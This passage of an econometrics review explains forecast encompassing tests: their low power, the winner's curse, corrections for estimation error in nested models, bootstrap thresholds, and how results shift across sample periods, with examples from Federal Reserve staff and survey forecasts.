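| Five block averages | 12% | 11% | 7% | 57% | 50% | 34% |

With 75 forecasts, no test does much better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The long-bandwidth Bartlett and cosine tests are at least as powerful as the rectangular one in nearly every column, so using them to control false rejections sacrifices little power here. Block averages lose much more power in the large sample.

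### Forecasts of rare losses

Power is even lower when the forecasts concern rare events. Banks forecast value at risk, the return that an investment has only a small chance, such as 2.5%, of falling below, and expected shortfall, the average return when it falls below that level. Dimitriadis, Liu and Schnaitmann (2020), in *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts*, simulated returns from two standard models of changing volatility and tested whether one model's forecasts encompassed the other's. They used samples of 250 to 5,000 trading days and horizons of one to ten days.

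Power was lower at horizons of five and ten days than at one or two, and lower for the total return over ten days than for the return on the tenth day. With 250 days and a ten-day horizon, the test rejected the null about as often when it was badly wrong as when it was true. A sample of that size contains only about six days with a return below the 2.5% level. Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that test results at ten days are unreliable with fewer than 1,000 trading days, and they note that international banking rules rely on ten-day forecasts and fairly short evaluation periods.

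Dimitriadis and colleagues then compared models for the S&P 500 share index over 3,000 days from July 2008. At one day ahead, they tested all 55 pairs of eleven models, and in 13 pairs the tests rejected both nulls, so neither model encompassed the other. At ten days, they tested the 21 pairs of seven models, and this happened in no pairs for the tenth day's return and in one pair for the ten-day total. They suggest that the ten-day tests' lower power or the higher correlation between the ten-day forecasts may explain the difference, so the results may not mean that combining models is pointless at ten days. Higher correlation also works partly by lowering power, since highly correlated forecasts leave little Δ to test.

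### How many forecasts a study needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asked how large an improvement must be to be statistically significant. Ashley simulated pairs of forecast errors with equal variances and recorded the ratio of sample variances exceeded by chance 5% of the time. The table converts those ratios into the smallest significant reduction in error variance for normally distributed errors.

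| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | Persistence of each error series | T = 40 | T = 80 | T = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concluded that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant, and that 40 to 80 is a bare minimum for an evaluation sample. Even these numbers are optimistic for planning, because if the true reduction equals the figure in the table, the sample reduction falls short of it about half the time, and power is about 50%.

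One of Ashley's examples compares forecasts of US share prices over 96 quarters. A time-series model had a mean squared error 16% below that of a no-change forecast, with a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 6%. Against a forecast of constant growth, the reduction was 8% and the p-value 22%. In another example, one model of the wheat market beat another by 19% with only 16 quarters of data, and the result was significant because of a single extreme quarter in 1996. Without that quarter the margin was still 15%, but the typical p-value rose to 8%.

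These sample sizes are for tests of equal accuracy, where the null is λ = ½, and they don't carry over directly to encompassing tests, where the null is λ = 0. The expected t depends on the distance between the true weight and its value under the null. With λ = 0.3 and σΔ/σc = 1, that distance is 0.3 for encompassing and 0.2 for equal accuracy, so 80% power takes 69 independent forecasts for the encompassing test and about 155 for the accuracy test. The accuracy test needs more forecasts as the true weight approaches one half. At exactly one half, the forecasts are equally accurate, so no sample is long enough to find a difference. The encompassing test needs more forecasts than the accuracy test only when the true weight is below one quarter, and so closer to zero than to one half.

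### What a failure to reject means

If λ is zero, a 5% test fails to reject in 95% of samples. In the four-quarter example with λ = 0.3, it fails to reject in 85%. A non-rejection is therefore only 1.1 times as likely under encompassing (λ = 0) as under a weight of 0.3, which is almost no evidence either way. At one quarter it is 2.4 times as likely, which is weak evidence for encompassing. Power is also low for Fair and Shiller's four-quarter weights of about a third. If a third were the true weight, a one-sided test would reject only about half the time.

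A non-rejection doesn't establish encompassing even when the test has high power. Suppose the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.1, so the test has 91% power against λ = 0.3, and the estimate is 0.16. The t-statistic is 1.6 and the test doesn't reject, yet the estimate is closer to 0.3 than to zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives a general warning against this inference, and against calculating power from the data after the test. Putting the estimated λ into the power formula only restates the p-value, because it makes the expected t-statistic equal to the observed one. Every test that narrowly fails to reject therefore appears to have just under 50% power.

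### Significant estimates from weak tests

When a test with low power rejects, the estimated weight is usually much too large. At four quarters in the example, the standard error of λ is 0.49, so only estimates above 0.81 are significant. The true weight is 0.3, but the significant estimates average 1.07. At one quarter, the standard error is 0.16, and the significant estimates, those above 0.26, average 0.40. A researcher who looked only at significant results would see the average weight on forecast 2 rise from 0.40 at one quarter to 1.07 at four, and might conclude that forecast 2 encompasses forecast 1 at longer horizons.

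Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the proportional exaggeration depends only on the expected t, which is the true effect divided by its standard error, and always grows as power falls. For two-sided tests at the 5% level, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a paper on medical trials, puts the exaggeration at a factor of about 2.9 when power is 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's example with 6% power, in which significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect and 24% had the wrong sign.

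Van Zwet and Cator showed that when power is below 50%, the usual confidence intervals for significant results contain the true value less often than they should. In the four-quarter example, a 95% interval that excludes zero contains the true weight only about 68% of the time.

One remedy for exaggerated estimates is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate further towards zero when its standard error is larger. If true weights in similar studies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinkage reduces the average significant estimate from 1.07 to 0.54 at four quarters and from 0.40 to 0.37 at one quarter, so most of the apparent rise with the horizon disappears. The standard deviation is hard to choose, and a wrong value shrinks the estimates too much or too little.

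### Intervals and equivalence tests

An interval for λ is more informative than a rejection or non-rejection. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 at both horizons, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.6 at one quarter and from −0.7 to 1.3 at four. The second interval contains 0, ½ and 1, so it is compatible with forecast 1 encompassing forecast 2, with equal accuracy and with forecast 2 encompassing forecast 1. Fixed-smoothing thresholds would make it wider still. Intervals are also more consistent across samples than test results. If two independent samples have the same standard error and the same true λ, the second estimate falls inside the first sample's 95% interval 83% of the time, while the results of two tests with 60% power agree only 52% of the time.

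To show that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which reverses the null hypothesis. The null is now that λ, the weight on forecast 2, is large enough to matter. The researcher sets a limit in advance and concludes that λ is negligible only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below it. If negative weights matter too, the lower end must also be above the corresponding negative limit.

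A researcher can base the limit on the gain from combining. In the example, a g of 1% corresponds to a weight of 0.1 one quarter ahead and 0.17 four quarters ahead. If the true weight is zero, showing with 80% power that it is below these limits takes about 620 quarters of data one quarter ahead and about 2,200 four quarters ahead. No economic series is that long. A looser limit of ½ turns the equivalence test into a one-sided test that forecast 1 is more accurate, which requires 25 quarters of data one quarter ahead and about 240 four quarters ahead. With 40 quarters of data, a researcher therefore has a good chance of showing that forecast 1 is more accurate one quarter ahead, but little chance of showing it four quarters ahead.

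## Forecasts from estimated and nested models

In many encompassing tests, the researcher computes the forecasts instead of taking them from a published survey or central bank projection. The researcher fits two regression models to R observations and uses them to forecast the next T outcomes. Errors in the estimated coefficients carry over into the forecasts and affect the test. These errors cause the most trouble when one model nests the other, meaning that the smaller model is the larger one with some coefficients set to zero.

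### How estimation error enters a test

Suppose a researcher forecasts a series by its average over the first R observations and never updates that average. If the average happens to be too high, all T forecasts are too high. The mean forecast error then varies for two reasons, the noise in the outcomes and the error in the average, and its variance is

(σ²/T) × (1 + T/R),

where σ² is the variance of the outcome. A test for bias that ignores estimation leaves out the second factor. With T equal to R, a two-sided test at a nominal 5% level rejects a true null 17% of the time. With T/R = 0.4 it rejects 10% of the time, and with T/R = 0.1 only 6%.

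*Asymptotic Inference About Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) derives the general correction for estimation error. The variance of an average computed from fitted models is the variance with known coefficients, plus a term for the estimation error and a term for the covariance between the two. The extra terms depend on T/R and on how much the expected value of the series changes when the coefficients change slightly. Researchers can ignore these terms if T/R is small, below about 0.1 in West's simulations, or if the expected value does not change. The second condition holds for squared errors and least squares, because the least-squares coefficients minimise the expected squared error, so a small change in them has almost no effect on it. A Diebold–Mariano test of squared errors from two non-nested models fitted by least squares therefore needs no correction.

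This exemption does not generally apply to encompassing tests of non-nested models. If the fitted coefficients make forecast 1 swing too widely, e1 becomes correlated with f1, and therefore with Δ, which is f2 − f1. Forecast 2 then appears to warrant a positive weight. West covered this case in a separate 2001 paper. The correction also depends on whether the estimates are updated. If the researcher in the bias example recalculates the average every period, the two extra terms cancel and the naive variance is correct.

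### Why the variance collapses when models are nested

Suppose model 1 always forecasts zero and model 2 forecasts βx, where x is a predictor known in advance. The null hypothesis is that x has no predictive content, so β is zero. If the researcher knew β, the two forecasts would be identical under the null. Δ and d would be zero in every period, so d would have zero variance and λ would be 0/0. West's theory requires a positive variance, so it doesn't apply.

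In practice model 2 uses an estimate of β, so under the null Δ is entirely estimation error. The standard deviation of Δ is about σ/√R, a tenth of the forecast error's standard deviation when R is 100. As R grows, the mean of d and its standard error shrink towards zero at the same rate, so their ratio, the t-statistic, keeps a stable distribution, though usually not a normal one.

To see why, let z be the product of the predictor and the next outcome's shock. The estimate of β at any date is proportional to the average of all past values of z, so under the null d is proportional to the new z multiplied by that average. If the researcher estimates β only once, the average is the same in every period and cancels from the t-statistic, leaving an ordinary t-statistic for z. The same is nearly true when T is much smaller than R, because the average barely changes. But if the researcher re-estimates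 β every period and T is comparable to R, the average includes more and more values of z from the evaluation sample. The terms in the numerator then depend on one another in a way that makes the t-statistic's distribution non-normal.

Clark and McCracken derived the distribution for one-step forecasts and simulated its critical values. They studied the usual t-statistics and two alternatives that replace the standard error, which shrinks toward zero, with the mean squared error of model 2 (MSE2).

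| | Mean of d (encompassing) | Mean of e1² − e2² (equal accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| **t-type**: mean divided by its standard error | ENC-T | MSE-T, the Diebold–Mariano statistic |
| **F-type**: T × mean / MSE2 | ENC-F | MSE-F |

Clark and McCracken proposed ENC-F, which they first called ENC-NEW, and McCracken proposed MSE-F. The thresholds below are for one-sided encompassing tests at the 10% level, with estimates updated every period. The corresponding normal threshold is 1.28.

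| T/R | ENC-T, one extra predictor | ENC-T, four extra | ENC-F, one extra predictor | ENC-F, four extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.61 | 3.51 |

The ENC-T thresholds are all below 1.28, the normal threshold at the 10% level, so a test that uses 1.28 rejects too rarely. In simulations with the correct number of lags, that test rejected a true null between 5% and 12% of the time.

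MSE-T rejects even more rarely, because the series it averages equals 2d − Δ². Under the null, d averages zero but Δ² averages about σ²/R for each extra coefficient, so the larger model looks worse. With 100 observations for estimation and 100 forecasts, MSE-T with the normal threshold rejected only 2% of the time in one of their designs. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (2007), by Todd Clark and Kenneth West, corrects for this by adding Δ² back to the difference in squared errors, which leaves 2d, and comparing the t-statistic with normal thresholds. Their adjusted accuracy test is therefore the same as the encompassing t-test.

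### Nested forecasts several periods ahead

At longer horizons the errors overlap, and the distribution also depends on the serial correlation of the errors and on the behaviour of the predictors. With one extra predictor, this dependence cancels out of the t-type statistics but not the F-type ones. With several, it affects all four statistics. The thresholds in the table are therefore not valid at every horizon. Clark and McCracken instead estimate the relevant long-run variance from the data, separately for each horizon, and simulate 5,000 draws from the distribution it implies.

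They tested this on artificial data modelled on two forecasting problems in US quarterly data. The first was to forecast output growth, with the gap between ten-year and one-year interest rates as the extra predictor, and the second was to forecast the change in core inflation, with the share of manufacturing capacity in use (capacity utilisation) as the extra predictor. For each horizon they fitted a separate regression of the multi-period outcome on current data. They chose the numbers of lags with the AIC, a criterion that balances fit against the number of coefficients. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 samples in which each test rejected a true null at a nominal 10% level, for the output design with R = 100 and T = 40.

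| Test and threshold | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 8 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENC-T, normal | 9.3 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 25.9 |
| ENC-T, simulated distribution | 12.9 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| ENC-T, bootstrap | 10.1 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| ENC-F, simulated distribution | 14.7 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| ENC-F, bootstrap | 13.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| MSE-T, normal | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
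| MSE-F, simulated distribution | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 12.4 |

The inflation design gave nearly the same result. ENC-T with simulated thresholds rejected the null 11.8% of the time at one quarter and 29.7% at twelve. A predictor with no value at any horizon would therefore look useful about two and a half times as often at twelve quarters as at one.

The simulated thresholds did worse than the normal ones here, although they come from the correct large-sample distribution. The simulated thresholds are lower and leave out the noise in the HAC standard error. With T = 40, there are only 29 forecasts twelve quarters ahead, and the Newey–West estimator used a lag length of 18. To check whether the simulated distribution was at fault, Clark and McCracken estimated its long-run variance from a very large separate sample and got similar results. The F-type tests don't divide by a HAC standard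 error, and their size hardly changes with the horizon.

Clark and McCracken concluded in their 2013 handbook chapter *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* that a careful choice of HAC estimator can also make tests of multi-step forecasts more accurate. An estimator that Robert Hodrick proposed in 1992 works much better than Newey–West when the smaller model is a no-change forecast, but it cannot be used when that model has estimated coefficients.

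### The bootstrap remedy

Bootstrap thresholds correct most of the distortion. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit an equation for the outcome that leaves out the extra predictor, so that the null is true by construction, and another equation for the predictor.
2. Draw from the residuals of both equations at random and use the equations to build an artificial history as long as the real one.
3. Run the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial history, including the re-estimation of both models each period, and compute the test statistics.
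4. Repeat this 999 times and take the 90th percentile of each statistic as its 10% threshold.

Each artificial history has the same R, T and horizon as the real data and a similarly noisy standard error, so the threshold rises where the statistic varies more. The equations in step 1 need not be exactly right. In the simulations, their lag lengths were estimated from each sample, and the tests still had roughly the correct size.

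Bootstrapping doesn't restore the power that encompassing tests lose at longer horizons. When the interest-rate gap was a useful predictor in the output design, the bootstrapped ENC-T test detected it in 74% of samples at one quarter and 21% at twelve, and the bootstrapped ENC-F test in 89% and 34%. The F-type encompassing test was the most powerful of the four in both Clark and McCracken papers. Fabio Busetti and Juri Marcucci reached the same conclusion for nested models in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy: A Monte Carlo Investigation* (2013), but found that its advantage shrinks for larger evaluation samples and multi-step forecasts, where the ordinary encompassing test with normal thresholds becomes relatively more attractive.

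No threshold protects against a badly specified smaller model. In one of the one-step designs, the outcome depended only on its own last two values, but the predictor was correlated with the outcome's value two periods back. With R = 100, the SIC, which penalizes extra lags more heavily than the AIC, selected a single lag for both models in 67% of samples. The predictor then stood in for the missing lag. Clark and McCracken report that ENC-F rejected 34% of the time with 40 forecasts and 47% with 100, against about 11% with the correct lags. These rejections correctly show that the predictor improves forecasts from a model with a missing lag, but they don't show that the outcome depends on the predictor. If a study chooses lags separately for each horizon, its results can therefore change across horizons because the benchmark changed.

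### Capacity utilisation and inflation

Clark and McCracken applied the tests to forecasts of US core inflation from 1976 to 2004, with 115 forecasts one quarter ahead. The smaller model used past changes in inflation, and the larger one added capacity utilisation. The table shows the bootstrap p-values for ENC-T. The implied weight on the larger model's forecast can be calculated from the reported F-type statistics.

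| Horizon (quarters) | Cut in mean squared error from adding capacity utilisation | Implied λ | ENC-T | Bootstrap p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.93 | 2.09 | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.70 | 1.72 | 4% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.70 | 1.92 | 3% |
| 8 | 25% | 0.86 | 1.75 | 6% |
| 12 | 31% | 1.11 | 1.56 | 10% |

Capacity utilisation improves accuracy most at two and three years ahead, and the weight does not fall. But the standard error grows, which raises the ENC-T p-value, so a researcher who used only that test and a 5% threshold would conclude that capacity utilisation helps only up to a year ahead. ENC-F had bootstrap p-values of 1% or less at every horizon. The Diebold–Mariano statistic lies between 0.50 and 1.13, so with normal thresholds it would not reject at any horizon, even at the 10% level.

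### Useful in principle and useful in practice

The weights in that table are close to 1 because the larger model uses everything in the smaller one plus an extra predictor. If that predictor has any value and the researcher knows the coefficients, the population weight on the larger model is exactly 1, however little the predictor adds. In practice, weights can fall between 0 and 1 because estimating the coefficients makes the larger model's forecasts noisier.

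The example with a zero forecast shows how this works. Let s be the variance of βx divided by the variance of the unpredictable shock. Estimating β from R observations adds noise of relative size 1/R to model 2's forecast. The best weight on the forecast that the researcher actually has is then approximately

λ = s / (s + 1/R).

At s = 0, λ is zero, so the encompassing null is the same with known and with estimated coefficients. The condition for equal accuracy changes from s = 0 with known coefficients to s = 1/R with estimated ones, where λ is one half. When s is positive but below 1/R, the larger model contains real information yet still forecasts worse.

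When forecasting four-quarter totals, the overlap between them makes the estimate of β noisier. If x has a persistence of 0.9, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 3.52, so 3.52/R replaces 1/R in the formula. The table uses s = 1% at both horizons.

| R (quarters) | λ, one quarter ahead | λ, four-quarter total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
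| 1,600 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

If the coefficients were known, every entry would be 1. With 400 quarters of data, the larger model is clearly more accurate one quarter ahead but barely more accurate for the four-quarter total. With 200 quarters, it would be more accurate one quarter ahead and less accurate for the four-quarter total, although the predictor is equally informative at both horizons.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White use this second kind of null in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006). They test whether two forecasts are equally accurate when each model's coefficients are estimated from a sample of the actual size. R must stay fixed as T grows, so researchers usually estimate the models on a rolling window. The estimation error and Δ then do not vanish, and the variance of the Diebold–Mariano series does not shrink to zero, even for nested models.

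With R = 50 and s = 1%, the expected squared error is 1.01 times the shock variance for model 1 and 1.02 times for model 2. Given enough forecasts, an encompassing test will show that x helps to predict the outcome, and Giacomini and White's test will show that model 1 forecasts better. Both results are correct. A researcher who wants to know whether interest rates contain information about future growth needs the first, while a forecaster choosing a model for next quarter needs the second.

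Clark and McCracken made 46 one-quarter forecasts of the change in US core inflation from 1987 to 1998, with and without the change in unemployment as a predictor. Adding unemployment cut the mean squared error by about 2%, from 0.420 to 0.412. No test of equal accuracy rejected at the 10% level, but all three encompassing tests did, ENC-T only marginally. The reported statistics imply a weight of 0.54 on the larger model, well above zero but close to one half. The equal-accuracy tests used critical values for the population null, so their disagreement with the encompassing tests mostly reflects power. Under the finite-sample null, a weight this close to one half is no evidence for either model.

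### Splitting an average to avoid the collapse

Pitarakis proposes an encompassing test for nested models that uses normal critical values at any horizon, without a bootstrap. The mean of d is the average of e1² minus the average of e1e2. Under the null, both errors equal the same shock in large samples, so the two averages cancel. Pitarakis keeps the first average and replaces the second with the midpoint of two averages of e1e2, for example one over the first 40% of the forecasts and one over the remaining 60%. The midpoint estimates the same population mean but weights the observations differently, so the difference keeps a positive variance. The test statistic is this difference divided by a Newey–West standard error.

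The split must be unequal, because with two equal halves the midpoint is the ordinary average. The closer the split is to half, the smaller the variance under the null and the higher the power. In the simulations below, both models used the outcome's latest value, and the larger one added a predictor with a persistence of 0.9. The size column comes from samples of 250 observations, which leave 187 forecasts one period ahead, and the power columns come from samples of 500, which leave 375. All tests use a nominal 10% level.

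| Horizon | Rejections of a true null, 40/60 split | Power, 40/60 split | Power, 45/55 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 83% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 55% | 68% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 53% | 65% |
| 24 | 13.1% | 52% | 63% |

In Pitarakis's results, size is much more stable across horizons than for ENC-T, but the samples are also much longer. Pitarakis does not report results for 40 forecasts, where HAC standard errors distort size most. Power also drops sharply at horizons beyond one period.

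Pitarakis applied the test to forecasts of inflation one year ahead in 23 countries, using data from 1970 to 2023, to see whether average inflation across the countries improves on forecasts from each country's own past inflation. For most countries the test rejected clearly with both a 40/60 and a 45/55 split of the sample, but Denmark's p-value was 0.43 with the first split and below 0.001 with the second. For Denmark, the larger model's root mean squared error was 0.8% higher than the smaller model's. Average inflation may contain some information about Danish inflation, but too little to offset the error from estimating the extra coefficients. The test is weak evidence for this because its result depends so heavily on the split.

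The test also assumes that the shocks have constant variance. With a 40/60 split, the numerator under the null is one tenth of the difference between the mean squared shock in the later segment and that in the earlier one. If shocks become larger over time, the numerator is positive on average even when the extra predictor is worthless. With 187 independent, normally distributed shocks whose variance is 20% higher in the later segment, a nominal 10% test rejects a true null about a third of the time. If the variance falls, the test can miss a real contribution from the predictor. The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 is in the later segment for all 23 countries, so some of the rejections may reflect larger forecast errors in those years.

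## When the sample period changes the result

A study that ends in 1991 and one that ends in 2001 can reach opposite conclusions about the same two forecasters. The true λ may differ between the periods because the forecasters or the economy changed. But the studies can also disagree because a recession or an inflation surge dominates the average in one period, because researchers chose their windows after seeing the results, or because statistical agencies revised the outcome data. Short samples also often disagree by chance.

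### The survey forecasts decade by decade

Coroneo and Iacone compared the median forecast of quarterly US output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast. They tested all 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016 and then each decade separately. The table gives their Bartlett statistics, which Shin and Schor later reproduced to two decimal places. Positive values favour the survey, and horizon 0 is the current quarter. The threshold is the fixed-smoothing critical value for a two-sided 10% test or a one-sided 5% test.

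| Period | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2016 (T = 120) | 4.47 | 2.64 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 2.24 | 1.83 |
| 1987–1996 (T = 40) | 3.92 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| 1997–2006 (T = 40) | 2.28 | 3.01 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 1.98 |
| 2007–2016 (T = 40) | 2.19 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.98 |

Over the full sample, the survey is significantly more accurate at every horizon except three quarters ahead. When the sample is split into three decades, it is significantly more accurate at four horizons in the first decade, two in the second and one in the third. The current quarter is the only horizon where the result is significant in all three. Coroneo and Iacone conclude that the survey's advantage beyond the current quarter declined sharply in the last decade.

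Shorter samples alone would produce much of this pattern. If the survey's advantage had been constant, a decade's statistic would on average be the full-sample statistic divided by √3, so 2.64 would become 1.52 and 1.96 would become 1.13. About 5 of the 15 decade results would then be significant, and 7 are. Chance could also explain the decline from one decade to the next. At two quarters the statistic fell by 1.29, from 2.52 to 1.23, but the difference between two such independent statistics has a standard deviation of at least 1.4. The other horizons add little evidence of a decline because their errors share the same shocks.

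These are tests of equal accuracy, so a significant result means the survey's weight is above one half. The weak results for 2007 to 2016 therefore don't show that the survey added nothing to the no-change forecast.

The same comparison gives different trends for three other variables. The table shows at how many of the five horizons the survey was significantly more accurate by the same test.

| Variable | 1987–2016 | 1987–1996 | 1997–2006 | 2007–2016 |
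|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Inflation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unemployment rate | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The Treasury bill rate is the best candidate for a real change. Its four-quarter statistic fell from 2.63 in the first decade to −0.46 in the last, a difference of more than two standard deviations. The obvious cause is that the Federal Reserve held short-term interest rates near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, when a forecast of no change was almost always right. That made the no-change benchmark more accurate, so the survey's weight could fall even if the forecasters were as skilled as before.

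### Federal Reserve staff against private forecasters

Economists have argued for about 25 years about whether Federal Reserve staff know more about future inflation than private forecasters do. The staff prepare a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, and the Federal Reserve publishes it about five years later. The forecast document was called the Greenbook until 2010 and is now called the Tealbook.

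*Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) concluded that Federal Reserve staff had considerable information that commercial forecasters lacked. The working-paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996), uses the error regression with the private forecast as forecast 1, so λ is the weight on the staff forecast. The staff forecasts run to 1991, and the private forecasts come from DRI, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms.

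A weight of one on the staff forecast means that it encompasses the private forecast. For inflation in the current quarter, the weight was 0.16 against Blue Chip, 0.62 against DRI and 0.59 against the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Four quarters ahead, the weights against the same three forecasts were 1.00, 1.53 and 1.73, with t-statistics above 3 after a correction for overlap. The weights for output growth varied more, and some were well below one.

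Romer and Romer checked whether one episode explained the result. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, brought inflation down sharply, and its staff predicted the fall while private forecasters did not. Without the forecasts from October 1979 to December 1984, the t-statistics fell somewhat, but the weights stayed close to one and significant at the 1% level.

*Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) extended the data to 2001 and used the free-weight regression to compare the staff with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2023) used the same kind of regression with Blue Chip forecasts up to 2016 and split the sample at 1994, when the Federal Reserve began announcing its interest-rate decisions. The table shows the coefficient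 on the staff's inflation forecast in both studies.

| Horizon (quarters) | D'Agostino and Whelan, 1974–1991 | D'Agostino and Whelan, 1992–2001 | Guisinger and colleagues, 1980–1993 | Guisinger and colleagues, 1994–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 0.10 |

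The staff kept their advantage in the current quarter but not a year ahead. In D'Agostino and Whelan's second period, the coefficients at three and four quarters were no longer significant. For output growth four quarters ahead, the staff coefficient fell from 0.76 to −0.97. *Are the Fed's inflation forecasts still superior to the private sector's?* (Gamber and Smith, 2009) compares the staff's forecasts with both surveys, and later studies cite it as further evidence that the staff's advantage declined.

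The drop in the four-quarter coefficient from 1.18 to 0.10 is too large to attribute to chance. Guisinger and colleagues' p-values for the hypothesis that each coefficient equals one imply a standard error of about 0.30 before 1994 and at most 0.32 afterwards, so the drop is at least 2.4 times its standard error. Robust standard errors are often too small in samples like these, but the break date came from a known policy change rather than a search through the data.

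The drop is harder to interpret because the private coefficient was also close to zero (−0.19) after 1994. The intercept was 2.05. Inflation stayed near 2%, and neither forecast explained its changes a year ahead. Guisinger and colleagues test jointly whether the staff coefficient is one and the private coefficient is zero. They reject this for the later period and conclude that the staff forecasts no longer encompass the private ones. But the private forecasts added nothing detectable, and the joint hypothesis was rejected because the staff coefficient was far from one.

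D'Agostino and Whelan's accuracy figures also changed less between the two periods than their coefficients did. The staff's mean squared error for inflation four quarters ahead was 39% below the survey's from 1974 to 1991 and 36% below it from 1992 to 2001. The staff's weight would therefore be above one half in both periods in a regression with no intercept and weights that sum to one. The free-weight regression has an intercept, so a forecast's lower bias does not raise its weight. In the 1990s the staff may have predicted the average level of inflation better than the survey did, but not its movements.

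Researchers also disagree about the cause. Romer and Romer attributed the Federal Reserve's forecasting advantage to the size and skill of its staff. D'Agostino and Whelan point out that a large staff should still have helped with year-ahead forecasts after 1991, and suggest that private forecasters caught up because the Federal Reserve became more open and more credible about low inflation. Inflation also became harder to predict, as the correlation between one quarter's inflation and the next fell from 0.84 to 0.32.

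Guisinger and colleagues think the staff's advantage came from knowing the likely path of interest rates. They used interest-rate futures prices to find dates when the staff's assumed path was right and the market's was wrong. On those dates, they could not reject the hypothesis that the staff forecasts encompassed the private ones at two to four quarters. When both paths were right or both were wrong, they rejected the hypothesis. But the four-quarter staff coefficient was 0.54 in the first group and 0.61 in the second. The test results differ mainly because the first group has 42 forecasts and the second has 160, so the comparison is weak evidence for their explanation. In a separate calculation, they attribute 20% to 30% of the gap in squared errors to knowledge of the path.

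*Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, 2026), the latest comparison, uses 318 forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, made between July 1980 and December 2019. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for the average of the two. These figures imply that E[e1e2] is about 1.475 and E[Δ²] about 0.26, so λ, the best weight on the staff forecast, is about 0.4. The best combination reduces Blue Chip's mean squared error by less than 3%. Since the 318 overlapping forecasts cover only about 40 separate years, the expected t-statistic for the staff's contribution is about 1.

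Over this sample, neither forecaster clearly encompasses the other. But in rolling windows of 100 forecasts, the staff were more accurate early on, and Blue Chip was generally more accurate from the early 2000s. Chudik and Martínez García add that Lukas Hoesch, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan also found weaker evidence of a staff advantage in recent years after allowing for changes over time.

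### When a few episodes dominate the average

The weight for a whole sample is an average of the weights in its different parts. Suppose the economy is sometimes in recession and sometimes not, and λ(s) is the best weight in state s. Then

λ = Σ p(s) E[Δ²|s] λ(s) / Σ p(s) E[Δ²|s],

where p(s) is the share of quarters in state s. Each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs and how strongly the forecasters disagree in it.

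Let λ be 0.8 in recessions and zero otherwise, and let the forecast difference be four times as large in recessions. If 5% of quarters are recessions, they receive 46% of the total weight, and λ for the whole sample is 0.37. In a decade without a recession λ is zero, and in a decade with four recession quarters it is 0.51. The test results differ because the periods contain different shares of recession quarters, even though the forecasters behave the same way throughout.

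The pandemic years will have this effect on any sample that includes them. The Chicago Fed found that average errors in inflation forecasts were about three times larger in 2020–24 than before the pandemic. Squared errors would then be about nine times larger, so in a test of accuracy those 20 quarters count for as much as 180 ordinary ones. (The same analysis found that projections by Federal Reserve policymakers, which are separate from the staff forecasts, were no more inaccurate than private ones in those years.)

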